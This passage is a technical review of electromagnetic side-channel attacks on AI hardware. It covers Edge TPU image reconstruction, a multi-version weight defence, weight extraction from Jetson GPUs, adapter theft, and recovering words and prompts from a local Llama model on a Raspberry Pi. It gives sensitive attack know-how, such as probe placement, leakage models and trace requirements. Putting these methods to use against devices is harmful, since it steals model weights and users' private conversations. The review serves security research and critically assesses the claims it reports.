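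The method that recovered inputs from microcontrollers would be hard to use here because it relies on measuring each multiplication separately. If the Edge TPU has 4,096 multipliers working at once, thousands of products contribute to the signal in the same two billionths of a second. A generative network can learn to produce a whole picture from this combined signal. In attacks of this type, the attacker runs known images on a device they control and trains the network to turn each trace back into the image that caused it. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss function, and Pankner and colleagues designed one for this task.

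The researchers reconstructed images from different network architectures on the chip, which shows that the attack works and that the leak is not specific to one design.

Reconstructions need checking, though, because a generative network also learns what pictures usually look like. A network trained on faces will tend to produce a plausible face even from a poor trace, so some of the detail may come from the training images rather than from the victim. Having someone use the reconstruction to pick the original out of a large set of similar pictures is a stricter test than judging general resemblance. It would show how much the trace itself reveals about a particular person or scan.

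An attacker who profiles one unit and measures another also needs the relationship learned from the first to hold for the second. Related work from the same institute makes this more plausible. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reports reconstructing images and sound from networks on reconfigurable chips, and finds that the attacks remain effective across operating conditions and individual devices. Those attacks used voltage sensors inside the chip, whereas Pankner and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions from a commercial chip that can't be reconfigured, so the result may not apply to the Edge TPU.

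### Training a network to vary its own signal

A company that builds a product around the Edge TPU cannot redesign the chip to leak less. Masking and shuffling usually require changes to the hardware, the instructions or the compiler, all of which Google controls. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) describes a defence that the company can apply without any of these changes, by training its network differently.

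The protected network has two or more sets of weights for each layer instead of the usual one, and each set works with every set in the other layers. For each input, the device picks one set per layer at random. With six protected layers and two sets for each, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, all of which should give nearly the same answers.

Training has to make the versions of each layer interchangeable but also meaningfully different. For every small batch of examples, the training program picks one version of each layer at random and adjusts only the weights it picked, so each version learns to work with any version of the neighbouring layers. To make the versions different, the researchers added a term to the loss function that penalises similarity between versions of the same layer, which favours weights that are accurate but far apart.

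Choosing between versions on the chip took some ingenuity. The Edge TPU appears to have no instruction for "if this, do that", and networks containing one failed to compile. In an early version of the defence, the researchers built the choice from ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For two candidate values x and y and a random number r that is either 1 or −1, they computed

output = ReLU(r) × x + ReLU(−r) × y

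When r is 1, the first ReLU gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is x. When r is −1, the output is y. In a later design, the chip runs all the versions of a layer in random order, and a selector keeps one result.

Switching between versions makes the attacker's measurements more variable. Suppose that, for a given input, one version of a layer produces a signal of 10 units and the other a signal of 14, with a measurement noise variance of 1. The average signal is 12, and switching adds a variance of (14 − 10)²/4 = 4, for a total of 5. If this happens in both groups of traces in the TVLA leakage test, the difference between the group averages stays roughly the same, but the t value falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An attacker can restore the original t value by collecting five times as many traces.

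The researchers also derived a formula for predicting the leak in other configurations. If t₁ is the score without protection, V is the number of versions and d is the smallest distance between any two of them, the predicted score is

t = t₁ / √(1 + R × d² × (V − 1)/V)

where R is a constant that the developer finds by measuring one protected network. For example, suppose the score is 100 without protection and 50 with two versions at a distance of 1, which makes R equal to 6. Using four versions at the same distance would lower the score to 43, and no number of versions would bring it below 38. Keeping two versions but doubling the distance would lower it to 28. Developers therefore gain more from making versions different than from adding more of them.

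In a test on one layer of a digit classifier, using three to eight versions, the predictions differed from the measurements by about 7 points on average. The researchers present the formula as an upper limit on the leak, but the derivation does not fully support that. The distance between two sets of weights limits how much variance they can add, but does not guarantee that they add any. For instance, two versions could differ greatly, but only in the weights for a corner of the image that is always blank, and they would produce identical signals. The formula is useful for planning, but a developer would still need to measure the finished product.

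### How much the protected network still leaks

The first tests compared three versions of a very small network for reading handwritten digits: one without the defence, one with the defence but its random choices fixed, and one with the defence fully working. The second version tested whether the extra operations hid some of the signal by themselves, and they did. Turning on the random choices then halved the t values again, but the t values for all three versions still exceeded the threshold of 4.5.

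They later protected two larger networks and measured each with 20,000 traces. The first was a classifier for small colour photographs, with two versions of every convolutional and fully connected layer. The second was EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, a network of realistic size, with three versions of its first two layers only. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, an evaluator can also use the change in t to estimate roughly how many more traces they would need to see the same leak.

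| Network and layer | Highest t before | Highest t after | Traces needed for the same t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier, convolution 1 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times as many |
| Photo classifier, convolution 2 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
| Photo classifier, convolution 3 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 times |
| Photo classifier, convolution 4 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 times |
| Photo classifier, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 times |
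| EfficientNet, convolution 1 | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 2 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |

Three later layers of EfficientNet also leaked less, although they had no extra versions of their own. Their t values fell by 54% to 77% because the varying output of the first two layers changed the numbers they received.

These reductions still leave every score in the table far above 4.5. By the same square-root rule, about a dozen traces would be enough to detect a leak in the photo classifier's first layer. The best result came from a configuration with very different versions, which brought the score below 4.5 for most of a network. In larger networks, the defence slows an attack, but needing four times as many traces may be only a nuisance to someone who owns the device and can record all week.

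The defense lowers accuracy slightly. On the digit networks, the early version reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, for example from 97.35% to 95.89%. The later version keeps the change below 1%. *No TPU Left Behind* describes the overhead as moderate. The chip runs every version of a protected layer and uses only one result, so two versions mean about twice the multiplications and stored weights for that layer. Protecting only the first few layers, as with EfficientNet, limits the extra work but leaves later weights in a single version.

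Lower t values also do not measure how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight. Two features of the design could help an attacker. All the versions are interchangeable, so the attacker needs only one working version of each layer. The random choices also enter the chip as extra inputs alongside the picture, and an attacker who could fix those inputs would switch off much of the protection, as the early test with fixed choices showed. An attacker who could work out from each trace which version ran might group the traces by version and analyse each group separately.

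### The secrets the defence leaves exposed

The defence addresses an attacker who measures emissions to extract weights. It does not stop someone who copies the model file from the device's storage, because the file contains all the versions. It also does not stop someone who trains an imitation on the device's answers, because the answers hardly change. The defence does not try to hide the network's layout or inputs, because its threat model assumes the attacker already has both.

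The defence does not address *TPUXtract*, because changing the weights does not change the type and size of each layer, which largely determine the signature that Kurian and colleagues match. The extra versions and selectors would confuse an attacker who did not expect them, but one who knew about them could add protected layers to the list of possible layers. The defence's evaluation suggests that the signatures survive. To line up their traces, the researchers located the layers with rules of thumb from *TPUXtract* and matched them against recordings of single layers. Knowing the architecture in advance made this easier, but the layers were still recognisable. Kurian and colleagues propose other defences against their attack, such as inserting dummy operations between layers at random or running unrelated work on the chip at the same time.

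It is less certain that the defence would stop the Karlsruhe attack. Random weights add variation to the signal, and an attacker who sees each picture only once cannot average it away. But the first layer works directly on the picture, and in the photo classifier its t value fell by only 10%. The researchers attribute this to leakage that depends on the input, which Pankner and colleagues exploit. The reduction was larger in EfficientNet, but the t value was still 146. An attacker could also profile a protected network, giving the generative network a chance to learn to ignore the changing weights. Repeating the image reconstruction with the defence switched on would show whether it works. Without that test, a camera maker whose main concern is the privacy of the pictures has little reason to rely on the defence.

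## Extracting weights from Nvidia Jetson GPUs

The attacks on the Edge TPU recovered layer settings and images, but no weights. Weights are hard to read from a chip that does many multiplications at once, because a probe records all the multiplications together. The same difficulty applies to Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU, used in robots, drones and smart cameras. Researchers have still recovered weights from two models of Jetson board, first with an attack called BarraCUDA and then with a more efficient one called Kraken.

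### Why parallel hardware looked safe

Suppose a chip does n multiplications at once, each adding an equal and independent amount of variation to the signal, and an attacker uses correlation analysis on one of them. Even without other noise, the correlation of the correct guess falls from 1 to 1/√n, which is 0.25 for 16 multiplications and about 0.03 for 1,024. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation. By this reasoning, parallel hardware slows an attack without stopping it, because n parallel multiplications require about n times as many traces.

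Parallel multiplications are a bigger obstacle when they share an input. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) studied a common accelerator design in which every unit multiplies the same input by a different weight. The units' signals are not independent, so their sum can resemble the signal of a weight that no unit holds.

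For example, suppose three units hold the weights 3, 1 and 9, and all receive the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7. The unit with weight 3 stores products containing 2, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits, as in the microcontroller example. The three units together store 5, 5, 10 and 12 one-bits. The correct guess of 3 has a correlation of 0.78 with this total, but a guess of 5, which is wrong for every unit, has a correlation of 0.97. Repeating the measurements would not help, because the mismatch does not come from random noise.

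In simulations without measurement noise, Brosch and colleagues found that wrong guesses ranked above the correct one at about 15 parallel units. They then built the design on a reconfigurable chip running at 1 MHz and measured its power use. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover two weights together. With eight or more units, the attack failed even with 100,000 traces. They concluded that parallel execution provides some security without extra overhead, and that a design with more than 15 parallel units does not need masking if power analysis is the only threat.

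That conclusion applies to an attacker who measures the power use or emissions of the whole device. Brosch and colleagues excluded probes that pick up one part of a chip, but recommend them for attacking more parallel designs. They also note that when the units process different inputs, an attacker can compensate by collecting more traces. An attacker can do both against a GPU running an image classifier.

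### Preparing a Jetson for measurement

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on the Jetson Nano, which has 128 general-purpose GPU cores, and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which has 1,024. It assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and inputs, has an identical board to practise on and can open the victim's device. For networks with 8-bit weights, the attacker must also be able to choose the inputs.

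The researchers removed the heat sink from each board, cooled the chip with an external fan and looked for the best place to put a small magnetic probe. At each candidate position, they ran their own network, sometimes with one weight fixed and sometimes with that weight random, and used a t-test to see where the two groups of traces differed most. They chose a spot between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit on the Jetson Nano and a spot between three capacitors on the Orin Nano. The attack doesn't require cutting into the chip's packaging, but it does require an open case and a board running without its normal cooling.

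They also had to find out the order in which the GPU adds up its products. TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks, does not come with readable source code, so they converted its programs into low-level instructions and worked out the order from those. The GPU keeps a running total in a register, a small storage cell inside the processor, and overwrites it with each addition. The attacker guesses each weight in turn, as on a microcontroller, using a leakage model that counts how many bits of the register flip at each step. Counting the 1s in the new total also worked.

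A GPU's clock drifts, and the GPU does not always schedule its work in the same order, so the same addition happens at slightly different moments in different traces. Shifting the traces to line up these moments took one or two days of computing.

The format of the weights determined how many guesses were needed. The Jetson Nano network used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the GPU multiplied each weight by its input and added the products to the total one at a time. The researchers assumed that each weight lay between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates. The Orin Nano network used 8-bit integers, but the GPU's instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights before it updates the total. Guessing all four weights together would require testing 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. An attacker who sets three of the four inputs to zero has only 256 candidates to test for the remaining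 weight.

### How much BarraCUDA recovered

The main target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters (weights and biases). A bias is a constant added to a weighted sum.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU clock | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
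| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time spent recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

In another test, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from a fully connected layer of 512 neurons on the Orin Nano, again with about 300,000 traces. All 512 neurons receive the same inputs, and power analysis failed against this arrangement in the Munich experiments. It probably did not prevent the attack here because the GPU does not do all the work at the same instant. When the researchers processed 16 images together instead of one, the number of threads (separate streams of instructions) in the first layer of EfficientNet rose from 512 to 7,232. The number of traces needed rose only to 500,000, because most of the threads were waiting to run. A layer's protection therefore depends on how many operations happen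 at the same time within reach of the probe, rather than on the total number.

The networks in these experiments had random weights, and later work suggests that this made the attack look stronger than it would be against a real product. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the five BarraCUDA researchers, simulated the attack and adjusted the noise until their results resembled the original ones. When the weights were random and the attacker was given the correct values of all earlier weights, the attacker used 12.24 million traces to recover the exact values of 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second layer's. When the researchers instead used a trained network and realistic images, and made the attacker rely on the weights already recovered, exact recovery fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

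With these results, an attacker would struggle to build even a working copy of the network. Qaiss and colleagues expect that extracting the whole network would fail even with much less noise. In another simulation, they found that 800,000 traces were too few to copy an eight-layer classifier when the noise was only about a fiftieth of the level estimated for BarraCUDA. Horvath and colleagues had expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the early ones, and thought that a well-funded company or state could extract a full model. Both expectations look optimistic in light of the simulations.

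Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker who recovered only a model's early layers could retrain the rest and reach nearly the original accuracy, with much less training data than training from scratch would need. The resulting copies were also better for designing images that fool the original. The attacker can tell when to stop recovering layers because the best guess for a weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. These tests used noise-free traces, so they don't show how easily someone could recover the layers from a Jetson.

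Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. Preventing physical access is hard when a company sells the device to strangers.

### Using parallel work as a signal

BarraCUDA predicted the activity of one thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, predicts the activity of many threads together. Its target was again an Orin Nano, but the clock ran at 920 MHz and the network used the GPU's Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying small grids of numbers. Tensor Cores are faster than the general-purpose cores that BarraCUDA attacked, so larger networks commonly use them. They also do more work in parallel, which makes any single thread harder to pick out.

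Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the researchers photographed the exposed chip in infrared to find the blocks that contain the Tensor Cores and their registers. They placed the probe above or near one of these blocks.

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, which Nvidia calls warps. In the network under attack, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs and updates 16 registers for each set of weights. The attacker knows all 16 sets of inputs, so one guess for a weight predicts what happens in all 16 registers. The predicted signal is

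P = b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₆

where b₁ is the number of bits that flip when the first register's old total gives way to the new one, b₂ is the number for the second register, and so on. The attacker calculates P for each recorded input and each candidate weight, and keeps the candidate whose values of P correlate best with the traces.

If an attacker predicts only one of the 16 registers, the other 15 add noise. Predicting all 16 makes the correlation √16 = 4 times as high if the registers vary equally and independently, so the attacker needs about a sixteenth as many traces. Real registers will not fit this assumption perfectly, but the calculation shows how parallel work can help an attacker.

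The second improvement uses the fact that a convolutional layer applies each weight to many parts of an image, at different moments within the same trace. Let x and y be two such moments, with predicted signals Pₓ and Pᵧ and measured signals tₓ and tᵧ. The attacker calculates

combined prediction = Pₓ + Pᵧ

combined measurement = (tₓ + tᵧ)²

and correlates these two quantities across all the traces. The researchers squared the measurement because this worked best in their experiments. They call the method a higher-order attack, a term from cryptography, where attackers combine several moments to defeat masking. Here there is no masking to defeat, and combining the moments simply reduces the number of traces.

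With these methods, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, which had 32 filters of nine weights each. The paper gives two averages for the number of traces needed, 300,000 and 100,000, without explaining the difference. Combining three moments at which a weight is in use reduced the number for one weight to about 10,000. The probe's position limits how many moments an attacker can combine, because each position picks up only some of them.

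Horvath and colleagues contrast their results with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA required. BarraCUDA did need up to 20 million traces for some parameters on the Jetson Nano, but it averaged 300,000 on the Orin Nano, so Kraken improved that average by a factor of three at most. Kraken's target was faster and more parallel, however, so this factor probably understates the benefit of the new leakage model.

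### The need to choose inputs

Kraken's results also depend on the attacker choosing the inputs. Each register update in the target network combined four 8-bit weights, and the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. Zeroing only two would leave 65,536 candidates for a pair of weights. An attacker who couldn't control the inputs would have to test all 4.3 billion combinations of the four weights and would probably need more traces.

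Giving the model known inputs is straightforward on a developer's board, which accepts any image file. It may be much harder on a finished camera, where an attacker has to present scenes to the lens and know exactly which numbers reach the first layer. An attacker can avoid that problem by loading their own files onto a captured device, but this requires some control over its software as well as its hardware.

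Deeper layers present another difficulty, because their inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. BarraCUDA suggests recording traces with random inputs and keeping only those in which the right three values are zero. Zeros are common in networks that use ReLU. If each value were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would qualify, and an attacker would have to record 2.4 million to keep 300,000. BarraCUDA also proposes calculating images that produce these zeros, but it is unclear whether this would work far into a network.

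### Time with the device

The times below convert trace counts into recording time for a camera that analyses 30 frames a second. They assume that the attacker records every inference, and they exclude the time needed to open the device, place the probe and analyse the traces.

| Traces | Where the number comes from | Time at 30 inferences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Kraken, one weight, three moments combined | 6 minutes |
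| 100,000 | Kraken, lower average | 56 minutes |
| 300,000 | Kraken, higher average; BarraCUDA average on the Orin Nano | 2.8 hours |
| 3 million | BarraCUDA maximum on the Orin Nano | 28 hours |
| 20 million | BarraCUDA maximum on the Jetson Nano | 7.7 days |

The assumed rate is close to what researchers have achieved. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that BarraCUDA collected around 15 million traces from the Jetson Nano in ten days, or about 17 a second. The GPU would allow much faster collection. A trace of the first layer on the Orin Nano lasted about 15 microseconds, and at 1,000 inferences a second an attacker could collect 300,000 traces in five minutes if the equipment could save them quickly enough.

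An attacker does not have to multiply these times by the number of weights, because each trace contains the whole layer. But each pattern of zeros isolates only one weight in a group of four, so covering a layer could take up to four sets of traces. The total time also depends on the weights that need the most traces, so the averages somewhat understate it. A visitor with a few minutes beside an open device might learn a weight or two, while someone who has bought the device could collect traces for an entire first layer over a weekend.

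### Why adapters are a smaller target

Many developers adapt a public language model with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) instead of training one from scratch. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Horvath and colleagues argue in *Kraken* that an attacker who can download the public model only has to steal the adapter.

LoRA changes a grid of weights W by adding the product of two much thinner grids:

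new W = W + B × A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a typical rank of 8, B has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they contain 32,768 weights, 1/128 as many as W. A model with 16 layers and two such adapters in each would have about a million secret weights. At BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes per weight, the analysis would take ten years on one graphics card, or about five weeks on a hundred.

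That estimate assumes that the attack works as well on a language model as on the first layer of an image classifier, which nobody has shown with a near-field probe. The main problem is choosing inputs. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before its first layer, so an attacker can choose the words but cannot set individual numbers to zero. In the version of Llama 3.2 1B that Horvath and colleagues examined, each result combines eight weights. They worked out a way to attack one weight while the contribution of the other seven stays constant. Even then, the attacker would have to test 5,106 candidates for the weight together with up to 4.3 billion values for the constant, or about 22 trillion combinations. Keeping that contribution constant might require an advanced technique such as inducing faults in the chip with a laser. An attacker could instead target the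 individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but the exact order of those multiplications is unclear.

Adapters also sit in many layers, so an attacker would still have to get past the early ones. The public model should help, because it gives the attacker a good approximation of each layer's input. But developers can merge the adapter into the public weights before shipping the product. The secret is then a small change to every weight in the grid, which measurement errors could easily hide.

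Adapters can also be stolen without a probe. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes copying an image model's adapter by sending the model artificial pictures and training an imitation on its answers. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting parts of the public model and the adapter so that only authorised users can restore them, but explicitly leaves physical side channels out of scope. The chip still has to multiply by the restored weights, and BarraCUDA and Kraken measure those multiplications.

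At five minutes per weight, extracting a model with a billion weights would take about 9,500 years on one graphics card. A wealthy attacker could divide that work among thousands of cards, but the model's depth and noise would still be obstacles. Qaiss and colleagues spent more than $5,000 on computing for the unsuccessful simulated attack on a 21-layer image classifier, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The researchers believe that better probes and more traces are unlikely to be enough, and that extracting a complete modern model will require new methods of attack.

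## Recovering words and prompts from a language model on a Raspberry Pi

Companies promote local language models as a way to keep conversations private. Meta's 2024 announcement of Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, describes applications "with strong privacy where data never leaves the device". Raspberry Pi made a similar promise in January 2026, when it launched an add-on board that runs such models, including the smallest Llama 3.2 model, without a network connection.

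Both promises are about the network, and they hold there because nobody can intercept a message that the device never sends. But the chip still gives off a field while it works on a private question. In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues used this field to identify words the smallest Llama 3.2 model was writing and to guess at the prompt behind them.

### ScaAR, the forerunner

The attack builds on ScaAR, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2025. ScaAR targets one private attribute of the input or output, such as the category of a picture, rather than the exact input.

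In ScaAR's scenario, a phone labels its owner's photos so that the owner can search them. The attacker profiles a similar phone with known pictures, then hides an antenna near the victim's locked phone. The experiments used a reconfigurable chip and a Raspberry Pi 3 instead of phones. The attacker had to choose among ten categories using one trace of each picture, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the reconfigurable chip, ScaAR classified small colour photos correctly 89.4% of the time with one classifier. With other classifiers and pictures, its accuracy ranged from 45.6% to 92.8%.

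ScaAR reached 96.3% accuracy on the Raspberry Pi 3. This is surprisingly high, because LeNet5, the classifier running on the board, gets only 72.4% of these photos right, and the attacker had only about 9,000 traces to learn from. If the board processed the photos one category at a time, a slow drift in temperature could have made the categories distinguishable for reasons unrelated to the pictures. This is less of a worry on the reconfigurable chip, where ScaAR failed in a control experiment that used a classifier with random weights. That suggests the leak there came from the trained network's own calculations.

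Liu and colleagues also made a first attempt at attacking a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, running on a Raspberry Pi 5. The trace grew longer with each token, so it revealed the length of the reply. They could also distinguish traces in which the model had just written "H" from those in which it had just written "Sad", the beginnings of "Happiness" and "Sadness". The leakage test detected this difference, but they did not recover an unknown word. Two of them then joined the team that tried to recover one.

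### Why the last step gives away the next word

The target was LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights. It ran on the Raspberry Pi's main processor using llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program. For each token it writes, the model's 16 layers turn the whole conversation so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. The last step multiplies the hidden state h by a grid of weights W, which has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary:

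z = W × h

The result z contains one score per token. The program converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token accordingly. Because Meta has published W, anyone who learns h can calculate the scores.

An approximate hidden state h may be good enough. In this example, h has only two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The true state is (2, 1), and an attacker obtains one of two inaccurate estimates.

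| Token | Its row of W | Score with the true state (2, 1) | Score with the estimate (1.6, 1.2) | Score with the estimate (1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | (3, 1) | 7 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| diabetes | (2, 2) | 6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| weather | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

The first estimate still ranks "cancer" first. The second ranks "diabetes" first and "cancer" second, so the attacker guesses the wrong word but can still identify the subject.

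The multiplication is a good target because it is long and takes the same form for every token. W never changes, so differences between traces largely reflect differences in h. However, the attacker cannot pick out single products, as they could on a microcontroller. The step has 128,256 × 2,048, or about 263 million, multiplications, and the trace has 11.25 million samples, so each sample covers about 23 multiplications. The attacker instead has to learn what the combined signal looks like for different hidden states.

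### From a trace to a ranked list of words

Alhalawani and colleagues first trained neural networks directly on the raw traces. The networks correctly identified which of 50 words the model was writing only 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. A network with more than a billion weights did no better than a small one.

The attack worked once the researchers turned each trace into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment. They shrank the image to 256 by 256 pixels and gave it to ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs. It identified the word from a single trace 97.2% of the time, and the word was among its five best guesses 99.95% of the time. The earlier training mattered a great deal. In a trial with 30 words, ResNet-18 reached 98.3%, while the best network without such training reached 23.9%.

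To find the source of the leak, the researchers covered one part of the image at a time. Covering a single patch in the middle third of the recording, at frequencies below 150 MHz, could bring the classifier's accuracy close to zero. They matched the middle third to the multiplication. Covering the beginning, when the processor loads weights, or the end, when it converts the results to another number format, made little difference. These results make it less likely that the classifier relied on an accident of the recording process.

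ResNet-18 could output only the 50 words on its list. In a second attack, a different image network predicted the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state from the spectrogram. Multiplying this prediction by W gave a score for each of the 128,256 tokens. For new traces of the 50 words used in training, the correct token scored highest 94.3% of the time.

Both attacks need many traces in preparation, but the second needs more.

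| Traces per word in preparation | Traces for all 50 words | Correct word chosen from the list of 50 | Correct word ranked first in the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 12,500 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The attacker would collect all of these traces on their own board. Each percentage in the table refers to a single 22.5-millisecond recording of one word at the victim's device. This is a good match for an attacker who gets only one measurement, because the model may write a particular word only once.

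### Words the attacker did not prepare for

The first attack assigns every token to one of the 50 words on the attacker's list, even though most of what a language model writes will not be on it. Suppose a reply contains 200 tokens, two of them on the list. The attacker could discard low-confidence matches, but if 5% of the other tokens still got through, there would be about ten false matches alongside the two correct ones. The 97.2% figure therefore does not measure how often a match in ordinary text would be right.

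When Alhalawani and colleagues tested the classifier on words outside the list, its confidence was lower for random English words and for words that language models use often, but remained high for medical words. They point out that this is itself a privacy breach, because the attacker learns that the conversation is about health even if the classifier predicts the wrong word.

The second attack can in principle find any token, so the researchers tested it on 25 words left out of training. At first the results were poor. The correct token had a median rank of 1,327 and was among the top 100 in 11.8% of cases.

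One reason was that the hidden states for different words resemble each other. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have no direction in common. For hidden states a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The average similarity between states for different words was 0.60, so a network could do fairly well by predicting what they had in common. The researchers subtracted the average state and trained the network to predict only the remainder. The similarity between different words fell to about zero, while states for the same word still had a similarity of 0.55. The median rank improved to 443. For the word "clinic", the network now suggested related words such as "doctor" and "patient".

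They then changed the training to reward ranking the correct token high in the whole vocabulary instead of closely matching the hidden state. The correct token's median rank improved to 54, and it was in the top 100 for 67% of traces. However, it was never first, and it was in the top five for 0.0% of traces, down from 2.6% with the previous training method.

A median rank of 54 may overstate how much the traces reveal. Training rewarded the network only for putting one of the same 50 words first. If it learned to rank all 50 near the top for every trace, a word outside that set could hardly rank higher than 51st, and a related medical word might rank just below that with little help from the trace. One test would be to average the predictions for all traces and check where the 25 words rank. If they still ranked around 54th, the individual traces would be adding little.

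An attacker could instead train the network to recognize many more words. At 500 traces per word, 5,000 common words would take 2.5 million traces, or about a month of continuous recording at one trace a second. A larger set might need fewer traces per word, because the network could learn from similar words, but it would also contain more words that are easy to confuse.

### Guessing the prompt

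The hidden state depends on every token before it, so it also carries information about the user's prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in models of this general type, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final hidden state, so in principle one exact state is enough to identify the whole prompt. The proof does not cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, as on the Raspberry Pi.

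Finding the prompt in practice is harder. The recovery method of Nikolaou and colleagues uses the exact hidden state at every position in the prompt, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the final state to future work. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also used the exact state at every position, and they recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An attacker with a probe has only an imperfect estimate of one state.

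Alhalawani and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce a likely prompt instead of searching for an exact match. The network converts the 2,048 numbers into 48 lists of numbers, which T5, a text-generating model, takes as input in place of words. They generated 2.68 million examples in software, each pairing a prompt with the hidden state it produced, and trained the network on about 95% of them. The prompts included web searches, medical questions and sentences built from templates.

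They then applied the network to hidden states estimated from 1,024 traces. The guessed prompt contained the right keyword in 88.7% of cases, and its average similarity to the real prompt was 0.82. One guess was "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim." In one failure, the network shortened "influenza" to "influen", which counted as wrong although a reader would understand it. In another, it replaced "sadness" with "sleep".

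These results come from a very narrow test. Every prompt told the model to say "hello" and a particular word, with no punctuation, and only that word changed. The network had not seen this exact wording in training, but a guess that asked the model to repeat some other word would still resemble the real prompt. An average similarity of 0.82 is hard to interpret without knowing how such a wrong guess would score.

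The keyword also appeared in both the prompt and the reply, and the researchers recorded the trace when the model was about to write it. Their measurements suggest that this helped. They compared hidden states for the 50 words across 17 differently worded prompts. States for the same word in different prompts had an average similarity of 0.82, while states for different words in the same prompt had a similarity of 0.71. The word about to be written therefore shapes the state more than the wording of the request does. This makes it easier to recover the model's output, but harder to recover a prompt that the output does not repeat. If a user describes their symptoms and the model begins its reply with "I'm sorry", the hidden state at that point may contain much more information about "I'm" than about the symptoms.

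A longer reply could make up for some of this. Each new token comes with another hidden state that depends on the same prompt, so an attacker who recorded 100 tokens would have 100 imperfect estimates to combine. A test with ordinary questions and full replies would show how much of each question the combined estimates reveal.

### How realistic the experiment was

The researchers fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 MHz. According to Raspberry Pi's documentation, this is the default minimum for the board, which normally raises its speed to 2,400 MHz when it is busy. If the last step sped up in proportion, it would take 14 milliseconds instead of 22.5 and yield about 7 million samples. The board also slows down when it gets hot, so the speed could change during a long reply. An attacker could prepare at several speeds, but the researchers published accuracy for only one. The earlier test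 by Liu and colleagues was even less realistic, because they lowered the speed to 300 MHz to suit their recording equipment.

A victim's device would also lack the electrical trigger that marked the multiplication in each recording. Alhalawani and colleagues propose finding the multiplication by comparing the recording with known examples, which seems plausible because the separate steps are visible in the trace. ScaAR's results on the reconfigurable chip also suggest that the missing trigger may not stop an attacker. Liu and colleagues used the chip's emissions to start each recording, and the attack kept most of its accuracy when they shifted the traces in time.

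Free-flowing text can be harder to recover than a reply dictated by the prompt. The model's last step produces scores, and the program may then pick a token at random according to the probabilities. When several continuations are about equally likely, the highest-ranked token may not be the one the user sees. The attacker might get another chance to recover the chosen token at the next step, when it becomes part of the model's input.

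The biggest uncertainty is whether the attack would work on another board. The training and test traces came from one collection, and Alhalawani and colleagues report no test on a second Raspberry Pi. Research on encryption chips suggests that changing the device matters a great deal. Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Portability*, found that their best attack needed more than 20 times as many traces when the device and the key both differed from those used in preparation. They also cite an attack on a wireless keyboard that always succeeded on the keyboard used for training but only 28% of the time on another.

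An attacker trying to recover an encryption key can collect 20 times as many traces by taking more time, since the device uses the same key again and again. But if one trace is not enough to identify a word in a conversation, the attacker usually cannot get the victim's model to write the same word in the same context 19 more times.

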